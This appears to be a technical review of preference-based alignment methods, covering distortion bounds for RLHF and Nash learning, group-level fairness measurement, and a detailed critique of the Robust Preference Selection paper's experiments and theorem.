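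No method can find A from those win rates alone. More data won't help if each user supplies only one comparison, because all the responses produce the same pattern of wins and losses. The distortion, the best possible average utility divided by the average utility achieved, can therefore be as high as

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for any method in the worst case. The table gives this limit for three values of $\beta$, with the upper bound that the paper proves for RLHF when nothing restricts how far the model can move from its starting point.

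| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable worst-case distortion | Upper bound for unrestricted RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable minimum. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average, achieves the minimum exactly.

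RLHF does much worse when the model has to stay close to its starting point, as it usually does in practice, and its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. The reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best. If people mostly compare A and B with a popular third response, the reward model can rank A and B in the wrong order. This does little harm while the language model can produce the third response, but if it can't, training may favor the worse of A and B. When the two responses in a comparison aren't sampled independently, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $\beta$.

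These bounds describe the worst possible population, so typical losses could be much smaller. They come from proofs rather than measurements of generated text, and they assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Still, the same reasoning applies to leaderboards that combine many users' votes with a single Bradley-Terry model. The top-ranked system may not be the one with the highest average utility for users.

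A good guarantee for the population does not extend to each group within it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this with GLHF, a method that can serve different users different mixtures of responses. It keeps one mixture and one weight for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of their mixtures, and each comparison updates every group that contains the person who made it. With enough data, no single mixture beats GLHF by much within any group. This condition depends on wins and losses, so it avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem with arbitrary constants. However, GLHF requires information about each user's groups, including when the system is in use.

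One test of GLHF used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The average worst-group distortion was 1.08 for GLHF, 1.12 for choosing at random with equal probability, and 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. Compared with random choice, Nash learning raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. This is good evidence that a rising average can hide losses, though choosing among four rated coffees is much simpler than generating text.

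### Close averages do not mean equal service

A small difference between the population-weighted and equal-weight means can make a system look fair. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report such a difference on PRISM conversations. P-GenRM is a reward model that writes a description of the user and a scoring rubric before it scores a response. The researchers sorted these descriptions into clusters of 18 to 930 samples, with a median of 105, and measured how often P-GenRM picked the response the user preferred.

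Accuracy was 65.32% over all samples and 65.21% with clusters weighted equally. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't overfit to majority personas and performs consistently across large and small groups. The averages support only part of this. If $n_g$ is a group's size, $a_g$ is its accuracy and $\bar n$ is the average group size, then

$$\text{sample average} - \text{equal-weight average} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_g, a_g)}{\bar n}$$

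The difference between the average over users and the average over groups shows only whether larger groups tend to have higher accuracy. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size and two small groups of equal size. One group of each size has 90% accuracy and the other has 40%. Both averages are 65%, although the model does worse than chance for half of all users.

P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58.06% in the lowest cluster to 75.08% in the highest, with a standard deviation of 4.01 points. These figures are a better measure of equal service than the two averages, but the averages are still useful for comparing models. A standard reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.4% over all samples but 60.6% with clusters weighted equally, so it did worse on smaller clusters, whereas P-GenRM largely did not.

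However, P-GenRM's own descriptions define the clusters. If it wrongly describes someone who wants blunt answers as wanting tactful ones, that sample joins the tactful cluster, where many correct predictions can hide the error. One person can appear in several clusters, because P-GenRM writes a new description for each situation. These results measure how well a reward model picks between existing responses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also used P-GenRM to train language models and had three other models rate the generated responses, but they reported those ratings only as overall averages.

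### The worst result is partly bad luck

Picking out the lowest group result makes a system look worse than it is, just as picking out its worst prompts does. Suppose a system has a true win rate of 50% in each of ten groups, and researchers collect 100 comparisons from each. Each group's result has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent normal estimates is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so the expected lowest result is 50 − 1.54 × 5, or about 42%.

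| Number of groups, each with a true rate of 50% | Expected worst result, 100 comparisons per group | Expected worst result, 1,000 comparisons per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| 50 | 38.8% | 46.4% |

A study that divides its users into more groups will therefore tend to report a lower worst-group result for the same system. The error is largest when a method serves all groups equally well, because any of them can then come out lowest by chance. Suppose another method truly wins 60% of comparisons in nine groups and 43% in the tenth. Its expected worst-group result is about 43%, slightly better than the 42% for the method that serves all groups equally well.

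By the same calculation, if P-GenRM's 50 clusters each had 105 samples and a true accuracy of 65.2%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.6 points and a lowest result near 55%. The actual standard deviation is smaller, at 4.0 points, and the actual lowest result is higher, at 58%, so the results don't show that P-GenRM serves any cluster badly. They also don't show that it serves all clusters equally well, because the result for a cluster with 18 samples has a margin of error of about 22 points.

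The simplest remedy, as with the worst prompts, is to measure the chosen group again on a fresh sample. In the example with ten equal groups, the fresh result would average 50%. Brodkey and colleagues did something similar by setting aside about 10% of their ratings to choose groups, though they had already seen some of the coffee data. A fresh sample gives an unbiased result for the chosen group, but that group may not be the one the system serves worst.

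Researchers who want to report every group can use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all of them contain the true values 95% of the time. For ten groups with 100 comparisons each, a simple correction widens the margin of error from 9.8 to 14 points. Without the correction, there is a 22% chance that at least one group will appear significantly below 50% when every group's true win rate is 50%.

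A claim that a method wins in *every* group needs no such correction, because the method has to pass a separate test in each group. But with 100 comparisons per group, a method whose true win rate is 60% in each of ten groups would pass all ten one-sided tests at the usual 5% level only about 1% of the time. Failing to show a benefit in every group is therefore weak evidence that some group doesn't benefit.

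Partial pooling takes a different approach and moves each group's result towards the overall average, by more when the group has little data:

$$\tilde w_g = \hat w + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}_g^2}\,(\hat w_g - \hat w)$$

Here $\hat w_g$ is the group's observed win rate, $\hat w$ is the overall rate and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates between groups, estimated from the data. If $\tau$ and the group's standard error are both 5 points and the overall rate is 50%, a group's estimate moves from 42% to 46%. Pooling usually reduces error across all groups, but it is risky for rare preferences. A group with a 20% win rate over 20 comparisons would move to about 43%, which could hide a serious failure. The raw result and the number of comparisons should appear beside the pooled estimate.

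### Missing labels and divided groups

All of these calculations require researchers to know which group each user belongs to. Often they don't, because nobody asked or because people preferred not to say. Suppose only half of the users with a rare preference are labelled as having it, and the method wins 20% of comparisons for those users. The true win rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 10%, if the method loses every comparison for the unlabelled half, to 60%, if it wins them all. Researchers can report 20% for the whole group only if they assume that labelled and unlabelled users get similar results. That assumption is doubtful when a preference is sensitive, because the people with most to lose from disclosing it may be the least willing to do so.

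Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, propose a way to train models when some group labels are missing. Their algorithm keeps the known labels and considers different ways of assigning everyone else to groups, so long as the group sizes roughly match each group's expected share of the data. It then trains against the assignment that makes the worst group's loss highest. They avoid guessing each person's most likely group, because a guess could be wrong or could reveal something the person chose to hide. They tested the method on images and tabular data, so its value for language models is unproven.

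Clustering people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, needs no labels, but it needs several choices from each person. It also finds only as many groups as the researcher asks for. If there are three tastes and the researcher asks for two clusters, the clustering will probably merge the rarest with one of the others.

Preferences can also differ within a known group. In the opening example, the method wins 60% of comparisons among users with common preferences, but it could win 90% for half of them and 30% for the other half. It would then lose most comparisons for 45% of all users, in addition to the rare group, and the table would not show this. Where members of a group have rated the same responses, researchers can measure the disagreement directly. Brodkey and colleagues compare the average utility if every member got their own favourite with the average utility under the best single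 mixture for the group. The difference is zero when everyone shares a favourite and the system is free to serve it.

Disagreement within groups can also cause problems for methods that minimize the highest group loss. If a group splits evenly over a pair of responses, no model given only the group's name can get its average loss on that pair below $\log 2$, or 0.69. If 95% of another group agree, the lowest possible loss is 0.20. Group robust training may therefore keep giving weight to the divided group after its loss has reached the minimum, while the other group's loss could still fall. Subtracting the loss of a model trained on each group alone from the shared model's loss on that group would show how much of the loss comes from sharing a model with everyone else.

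## A worked check of one published robustness claim

Robust Preference Selection (RPS) is a good case for these checks because Mao and colleagues published enough detail to test most of their claim. In October 2025 they reported win rates of up to 69% on under-represented preferences, without retraining any model. Their results support a real but smaller advantage for one of their three models, and don't show that RPS works for the reason they give.

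### How the method works

RPS needs a prompt, a language model and a target direction, such as equal weight on helpfulness and verbosity (45°). It has three steps:

1. Choose five directions within 30° of the target.
2. Write each direction into the system prompt in turn and generate one response for it.
3. Score all five responses at the original target and return the one with the highest score.

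The system prompt instructs the model to maximise helpfulness times one weight plus verbosity times another, and only the two weights change between candidates. Suppose the target is 45°. The direction at 25° produces a response that scores 75 for helpfulness and 55 for verbosity, and the direction at 60° produces one that scores 65 and 70. With the target's weights, the two responses score 91.9 and 95.5, so RPS returns the second, although it came from a direction that gives more weight to verbosity than the user does. Mao and colleagues call this last step "consensus selection", but it picks the response with the highest weighted score and involves no voting.

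The idea is that a model performs worse on preference directions far from those it was trained on. A neighbouring direction closer to the training range should produce better responses, and scoring those responses against the target direction should reject any that differ too much from what the user wants.

The published algorithm has no rule for spacing the directions. It generates some within the 30° limit and keeps the five closest to the target. If the spacing were very fine, all five would be almost identical to the target and RPS would amount to ordinary sampling.

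### What the experiment compared

The baseline generates five responses at the target direction and keeps the best one. Both systems select responses with the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained for DPA. Mao and colleagues compared the systems on three seven-billion-parameter models: the DPA model, Zephyr-β and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they use as an example of supervised fine-tuning. They took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, 503 from HelpSteer and 518 from HelpSteer2, three datasets of prompts with rated responses. Testing each model on each dataset at eight target directions, from 10° to 45° in steps of 5°, gives 72 win rates. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of responses once, in random order, and could declare a tie.

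This is a better test than most because both systems get the same number of candidates and use the same selection score. Mao and colleagues also ran a human study, released their code and repeated the whole test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from a different developer.

The comparison between training methods is weaker because it uses only one model per method. The DPA model and Zephyr-β share a starting point, but Mistral-7B-Instruct has a different one, so a difference between its results and theirs may not be due to the training method.

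### Two judges and a human study

The table gives the win rate in per cent, averaged from the separate results for the eight directions, first with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and then with Claude.

| Model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 59.7 / 53.4 | 59.9 / 56.4 | 60.8 / 54.3 |
| Zephyr-β | 52.1 / 51.1 | 53.2 / 51.7 | 53.8 / 53.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.0 / 51.3 | 57.0 / 52.1 | 68.0 / 58.7 |

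RPS stays above 50% in all nine cases under both judges. GPT-4o-mini put it ahead in all 72 tests and Claude in 69. The tests share prompts and models, so they aren't 72 independent pieces of evidence, but results this consistent would be surprising if RPS had no advantage anywhere.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. The 69% in the headline is the DPA model's win rate on UltraFeedback at 45° with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (69.1%). With Claude as the judge, the win rate in the same setting was 57.6%, which is less than 8 points above an even split, compared with 19 for GPT-4o-mini. With 2,000 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so random variation in the prompts can't explain the difference.

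Mao and colleagues also claim that the advantage grows as the target moves away from the training range. The next table shows this for the DPA model, the only one with a defined training range. The second column gives the share of the 60° neighbourhood that lies inside that range, and the remaining columns give win rates from GPT-4o-mini and Claude, in that order.

| Target | Neighbourhood inside training range | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
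|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1/3 | 55.1 / 53.4 | 56.1 / 54.9 | 54.9 / 50.7 |
| 15° | 1/4 | 56.2 / 53.3 | 57.3 / 58.7 | 56.2 / 51.6 |
| 20° | 1/6 | 53.4 / 53.6 | 58.0 / 58.9 | 57.8 / 53.0 |
| 25° | 1/12 | 58.1 / 50.3 | 59.1 / 58.4 | 59.5 / 50.5 |
| 30° | Edge only | 59.3 / 51.3 | 60.2 / 58.2 | 61.3 / 52.0 |
| 35° | None | 61.2 / 52.4 | 61.5 / 58.6 | 63.0 / 56.3 |
| 40° | None | 64.9 / 55.0 | 62.8 / 51.5 | 65.1 / 59.7 |
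| 45° | None | 69.1 / 57.6 | 64.3 / 52.2 | 68.8 / 60.9 |

On HelpSteer, the win rate rises from 56.1% to 64.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but falls from 54.9% to 52.2% with Claude. On HelpSteer2, it rises clearly with both judges. On UltraFeedback, the win rate with Claude dips in the middle and ends only four points above where it started. The trend is therefore well supported on one of the three datasets.

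The human study covers HelpSteer2 at 20° and 45°. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Each cell below gives the win rates according to GPT-4o-mini, Claude and the workers, in that order.

| Model | 20° | 45° |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 57.8 / 53.0 / 50.6 | 68.8 / 60.9 / 72.1 |
| Zephyr-β | 53.6 / 51.6 / 52.9 | 54.5 / 51.5 / 50.4 |
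| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58.9 / 53.4 / 55.6 | 94.3 / 83.5 / 85.5 |

For the DPA model at 45°, the workers favoured RPS more often than either language model did. This is the paper's best evidence that RPS can produce responses people prefer. The workers saw almost no difference for that model at 20°, and little difference for Zephyr-β at either angle.

However, the workers were applying a preference described in their instructions, not one they necessarily held. The instructions defined verbosity as "how appropriate the length and level of detail is". Under that definition an answer can lose for being too long, although a direction of 45° is supposed to reward length. The prompt for the language-model judges named verbosity without defining it, so the workers and the models may have judged different things. Workers earned one cent per comparison, or 60 cents an hour if they spent a minute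 on each, which gave them little reason to read closely. Mao and colleagues required a 95% approval rate on past tasks, but they don't report how often the three workers agreed or what happened when one chose A, one chose B and one declared a tie.

### What the test directions measure

All eight directions include a preference for more verbosity, so a judge that favours length would overstate RPS's success whenever RPS returns the longer answer. Mao and colleagues don't report answer lengths. In one of their examples, a user asks Zephyr-β for synonyms for "beautiful". The baseline gives 10 and a short explanation, RPS gives 50, and GPT-4o-mini picks the RPS answer. That may be the right choice for someone who values length as much as helpfulness, but it suggests that a longer answer could win easily.

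Generation time gives one indirect clue about length. Mao and colleagues timed 1,000 generations from Mistral-7B-Instruct for each system, and both took 4.67 hours. If the model stopped as soon as each response was complete, the two sets of candidates had about the same total length, but RPS could still have selected longer responses from its set.

Another example shows that a bad answer can still win. A user asks Mistral-7B-Instruct to explain "master slave replication nsql", probably a misspelling of NoSQL, a family of databases. Both systems instead explain NSQ, a messaging platform. GPT-4o-mini picks the RPS answer, and Mao and colleagues praise its greater technical detail, but the user probably learns nothing useful from either answer.

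The directions also fit poorly with Mao and colleagues' explanation of why RPS works, which is that it draws on regions of the preference space where the model is well trained. Wang and colleagues trained the DPA model on directions from −45° to 0°. At a target of 45°, the neighbourhood runs from 15° to 75°, so none of the five candidates can come from a direction in the training range. Yet the gains measured by GPT-4o-mini are largest at this target on every dataset, and those measured by Claude are largest there on two of them.

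A weaker version of the explanation could still be right. A direction at 15° is closer to training than one at 45°, so it may be easier for the model. But the neighbourhood also includes directions between 45° and 75°, and by the same reasoning their candidates should be worse than the baseline's. If RPS often returns one of those, its advantage must come from something else, such as greater length or more varied candidates. Counting how often each direction supplied the selected response would test this without generating new responses.

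Zephyr-β and Mistral-7B-Instruct have no training range to measure distance from, and their results don't look like an effect of distance either. At 45°, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct has a win rate of 52.4% on UltraFeedback, 59.8% on HelpSteer and 94.3% on HelpSteer2, even though the model, direction and method are the same in all three.

The 94.3% is much higher than the 69% in the headline and needs an explanation. If each system's candidates have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the judge applies the selection score, RPS could reach 94% only if its average candidate were about 1.5 standard deviations better than the baseline's. Changing two numbers in the prompt seems unlikely to produce such a large improvement when the model never learned what the numbers mean, and it had no such effect on the other two datasets. The second judge and the workers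 also found a large difference, so the first judge alone isn't responsible. A fault in the baseline's responses, such as answers that stop too early, is worth ruling out.

*One Model for All* (2026), a paper on controlling several objectives with one model, counts a preference as "unseen" if its combination of weights did not occur in training but lies between combinations that did. It reports no loss of performance on these. For the DPA model, Mao and colleagues instead test directions beyond the end of the training range, which is a harder problem. Good results between known directions therefore don't show that RPS is unnecessary, and a model that does badly beyond them may still handle other new directions.

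### Which scores selected the responses

The selection score may also contain a mistake. According to Wang and colleagues, the reward model has ten outputs. The first five are HelpSteer's attributes, which they list as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other five are UltraFeedback's attributes, such as honesty and truthfulness, which all concern quality. Mao and colleagues write that they used the first output for helpfulness and the sixth for verbosity. If the outputs follow the listed order, verbosity is the fifth, and the sixth is a quality rating.

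In that case neither system selected for length, and a target of 45° gave equal weight to two measures of quality. The comparison would still be fair, because both systems used the same score, but it would not test selection at the stated preference. The error might be only in the description. The reward model's input template lists six attributes, with verbosity last, which could explain the wrong number. The released code should show which output the experiment used.

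Even with the right output, Mao and colleagues have to assume that the reward model gives meaningful scores for every direction, including unusual ones. They present no test of this. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, describes reward models' ability to generalise across preferences as largely unexplored. It evaluates 24 reward models, partly by how often they pick the best of several responses, as the reward model must do in RPS.

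Wang and colleagues had already found a mismatch between this reward model and an outside judge. The DPA model clearly beat Zephyr-β on the reward model's scores, but was only competitive when GPT-4-turbo compared each model's answers with reference answers. They suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences. A response that scores well at the target may therefore not be the one a judge or a user would pick.

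### Two gaps in the theorem

Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that RPS beats the baseline. They assume that responses from neighbouring directions have a higher average score than responses from the target direction. They then claim that the neighbours' scores *stochastically dominate* the baseline's, meaning that a neighbour's response is at least as likely as a baseline response to reach any given score. Dominance would make the best of five neighbours' responses score higher on average than the best of five baseline responses.

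But a higher average doesn't imply dominance. Suppose every neighbour's response scores 60, while responses at the target score 50 four times in five and 90 one time in five, for an average of 58. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the baseline's five candidates scores 90. The baseline's best response therefore averages 76.9, while the neighbours' best is still 60.

In an appendix, Mao and colleagues restate the theorem with dominance as an assumption, which repairs this step but leaves another gap. They measure each neighbour's score at the neighbour's own direction, while RPS selects at the target. To connect the two, they assume *local consistency*, which means that a response's score changes little when the direction changes little. For two directions an angle $\alpha$ apart, they show that

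$$\big|v_{\text{target}} \cdot r - v_i \cdot r\big| \le 2R \sin(\alpha/2)$$

where $R$ is the largest possible length of the score vector. With two attributes scored from 0 to 100, $R$ is about 141, so at 30° the two scores can differ by as much as 73 points. An error far smaller than that can cancel the neighbour's advantage.

For example, suppose the target direction is 45° and a neighbour is at 15°. The neighbour always produces a response that scores (85, 30), and the target direction always produces one that scores (60, 60). Measured along its own direction, the neighbour's response scores 89.9, which is higher than the 84.9 that the target's response scores along the target direction. Measured along the target direction, the neighbour's response scores only 81.3. RPS therefore does worse than the baseline even though both assumptions hold, so the restated theorem is false as written.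 Taking more candidates doesn't help, because every candidate from a given direction is the same.

In the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, Mao and colleagues soften the original wording by saying that the result holds "under mild conditions", namely that nearby directions are better trained and that scores change smoothly with the angle. The example above meets both conditions, at least as the appendix defines them, so the gap remains.

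The evidence for local consistency is also weaker than it looks. On HelpSteer2, Mao and colleagues found that scores at directions 5° apart had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.93 to 0.96 at 10°. They take this as support for the whole 30° neighbourhood, but they tested nothing beyond 10°, and the correlation fell faster from 5° to 10° than from 0° to 5°. A high correlation across many prompts is also weak evidence that the five candidates for one prompt keep the same order.

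The theorem would be correct if it assumed that the neighbours' responses dominate when scored *at the target*, because the best of them would then dominate too. But this assumes most of what the experiment was meant to establish. The assumption is easy to test, because the reward model has already scored every candidate from both systems. If Mao and colleagues published the two distributions of target scores for each angle, readers could see whether the neighbours' candidates are better on average, more varied, or both.

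They add that the advantage grows with the number of candidates, which isn't generally true either. Suppose each response scores either 90 or 50, with a 30% chance of 90 for the neighbours and 20% for the baseline. The average gap between the two systems' best responses is 4.0 points with one candidate and 6.8 with three, but only 3.2 with ten, because with ten candidates both systems usually produce at least one 90.

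### Error bars and chosen settings

In published averages such as 58.7 ± 6.1 for the DPA model on UltraFeedback, the figure after the plus-or-minus sign is the standard deviation of the win rate across directions, not a margin of error. It mostly shows how much the result changes with the angle. For Claude, Mao and colleagues describe the figure as the spread over three runs of the judge. That can hardly be right for Mistral-7B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, where it is 11.4 points. Rerunning a judge on the same 4,000 or so pairs shouldn't move the average that much, and the standard deviation across the eight directions is almost the same, at 11.7 points.

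If verdicts on the same prompt at different angles have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error is about 1.4 points for the UltraFeedback average and about 2.7 points for the averages on the two smaller datasets. The DPA model's advantage is then clear on every dataset with either judge. Zephyr-β's UltraFeedback average is distinguishable from 50% with GPT-4o-mini as judge (52.1%) but not with Claude (51.1%). Mao and colleagues also don't say how they scored ties, so the size of each lead is uncertain.

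Some of the published averages don't match the results behind them. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, the table of averages gives 65.4%, the text gives 67.3%, and the eight separate results average 68.0%. Seven of GPT-4o-mini's nine published averages are 0.4 to 2.6 points lower than the averages of their entries. They may include additional directions, since one appendix mentions versions up to number ten. Two of Claude's averages are too high for their entries. The larger error is for Zephyr-β on HelpSteer2, where the published average is 56.2% but the entries average 53.7%. These discrepancies don't change which system is ahead.

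GPT-4o-mini's results also vary less than one would expect. With about 500 prompts and new responses at each angle, chance should move a win rate by a point or two from one angle to the next. Yet on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the win rate rises at every step for all three models, and for Zephyr-β on HelpSteer2 no step is larger than 0.3 points. Claude's win rate for Zephyr-β on HelpSteer2 falls from 63.5% at 40° to 51.5% at 45°, so GPT-4o-mini's smooth curve is unlikely to be due to responses that hardly changed between angles. The verdicts for individual prompts would help explain the difference.

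The choice of settings matters more for the main claim. Mao and colleagues say that they picked the 30° limit in preliminary pilots, without saying which prompts the pilots used. They later tried other settings on HelpSteer2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Candidates | Limit | DPA | Zephyr-β | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30° | 54.3 | 49.4 | 56.4 |
| 4 | 30° | 56.4 | 49.6 | 56.2 |
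| 5 | 20° | 54.8 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 40° | 57.9 | 50.1 | 55.9 |
| 5 | 30° (main test) | 60.8 | 53.5 | 67.3 |

All three models do best at the setting used in the main test. For Zephyr-β, it is the only setting with a notable advantage, since the other four give win rates of 48.5 to 50.1%. If the pilots used the test prompts, the main results are too optimistic. The DPA model still wins at least 54% at every setting, so the choice of setting affects the size of its advantage but not whether it has one.

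Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate rises from 56.2% with four candidates to 67.3% with five, which is hard to explain. Both systems presumably got the extra candidate, so the advantage should barely change. If the neighbours' responses were better on average by a fixed amount, or somewhat more varied, the win rate would rise only to about 57%. An 11-point rise suggests that the fifth direction was very different from the others, or that something else changed between the two runs.

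### What the evidence supports

For the DPA model, when the user asks for helpful and longer answers, five candidates from varied directions have an average win rate over five from the target direction of about 60% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 53 to 56% with Claude, across the tested angles. Human workers also preferred the varied candidates at 45° on the one dataset they judged. For Zephyr-β, the advantage is small and disappears when the settings change. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it is mostly small, except near 45° on HelpSteer2, where it is unusually large.

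"Under-represented" here means outside the range of directions that Wang and colleagues chose for training. The experiment doesn't show that few people want long answers, and no one took part as a holder of a rare preference. It also doesn't show how well the responses served the stated preference, because Mao and colleagues report only win rates. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same reward model but reports average helpfulness and verbosity scores separately for generated answers. Reporting both averages and word counts for RPS and its baseline at each angle would show whether RPS improves helpfulness or mainly adds length.

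Further experiments could separate nearness to training from the other possible causes:

| Experiment with the DPA model | If nearness to training is the cause | If something else is |
|---|---|---|
| Use only neighbours nearer to training, then only those farther away | The nearer ones beat the baseline and the farther ones lose | Both win, which suggests variety, or only the farther ones do, which suggests length |
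| Keep the target fixed and vary the wording of the prompt | RPS beats this control | The two are about even |
| Test a target inside the training range, such as −22° | RPS has little or no advantage | RPS has a similar advantage |
| Test a target that asks for more brevity, such as −60° | RPS wins about as often as at 15°, which is equally far outside the range | RPS wins less often, if length was the cause |
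| Retrain the model on directions up to 45° | The advantage at 45° shrinks | The advantage stays |

The last experiment takes the most resources because it requires training, while the others need only new responses and verdicts. But the choice of training preferences is itself a research topic. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for instance, proposes aligning models with an adversarial distribution of preferences.

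No independent replication of RPS or published reply to it appears to have come out by early October 2026. A lack of compute is unlikely to be the reason, since varying the wording for one model at two directions on HelpSteer2 would take 5,180 new responses, or about a day on a single GPU at the speed Mao and colleagues measured.
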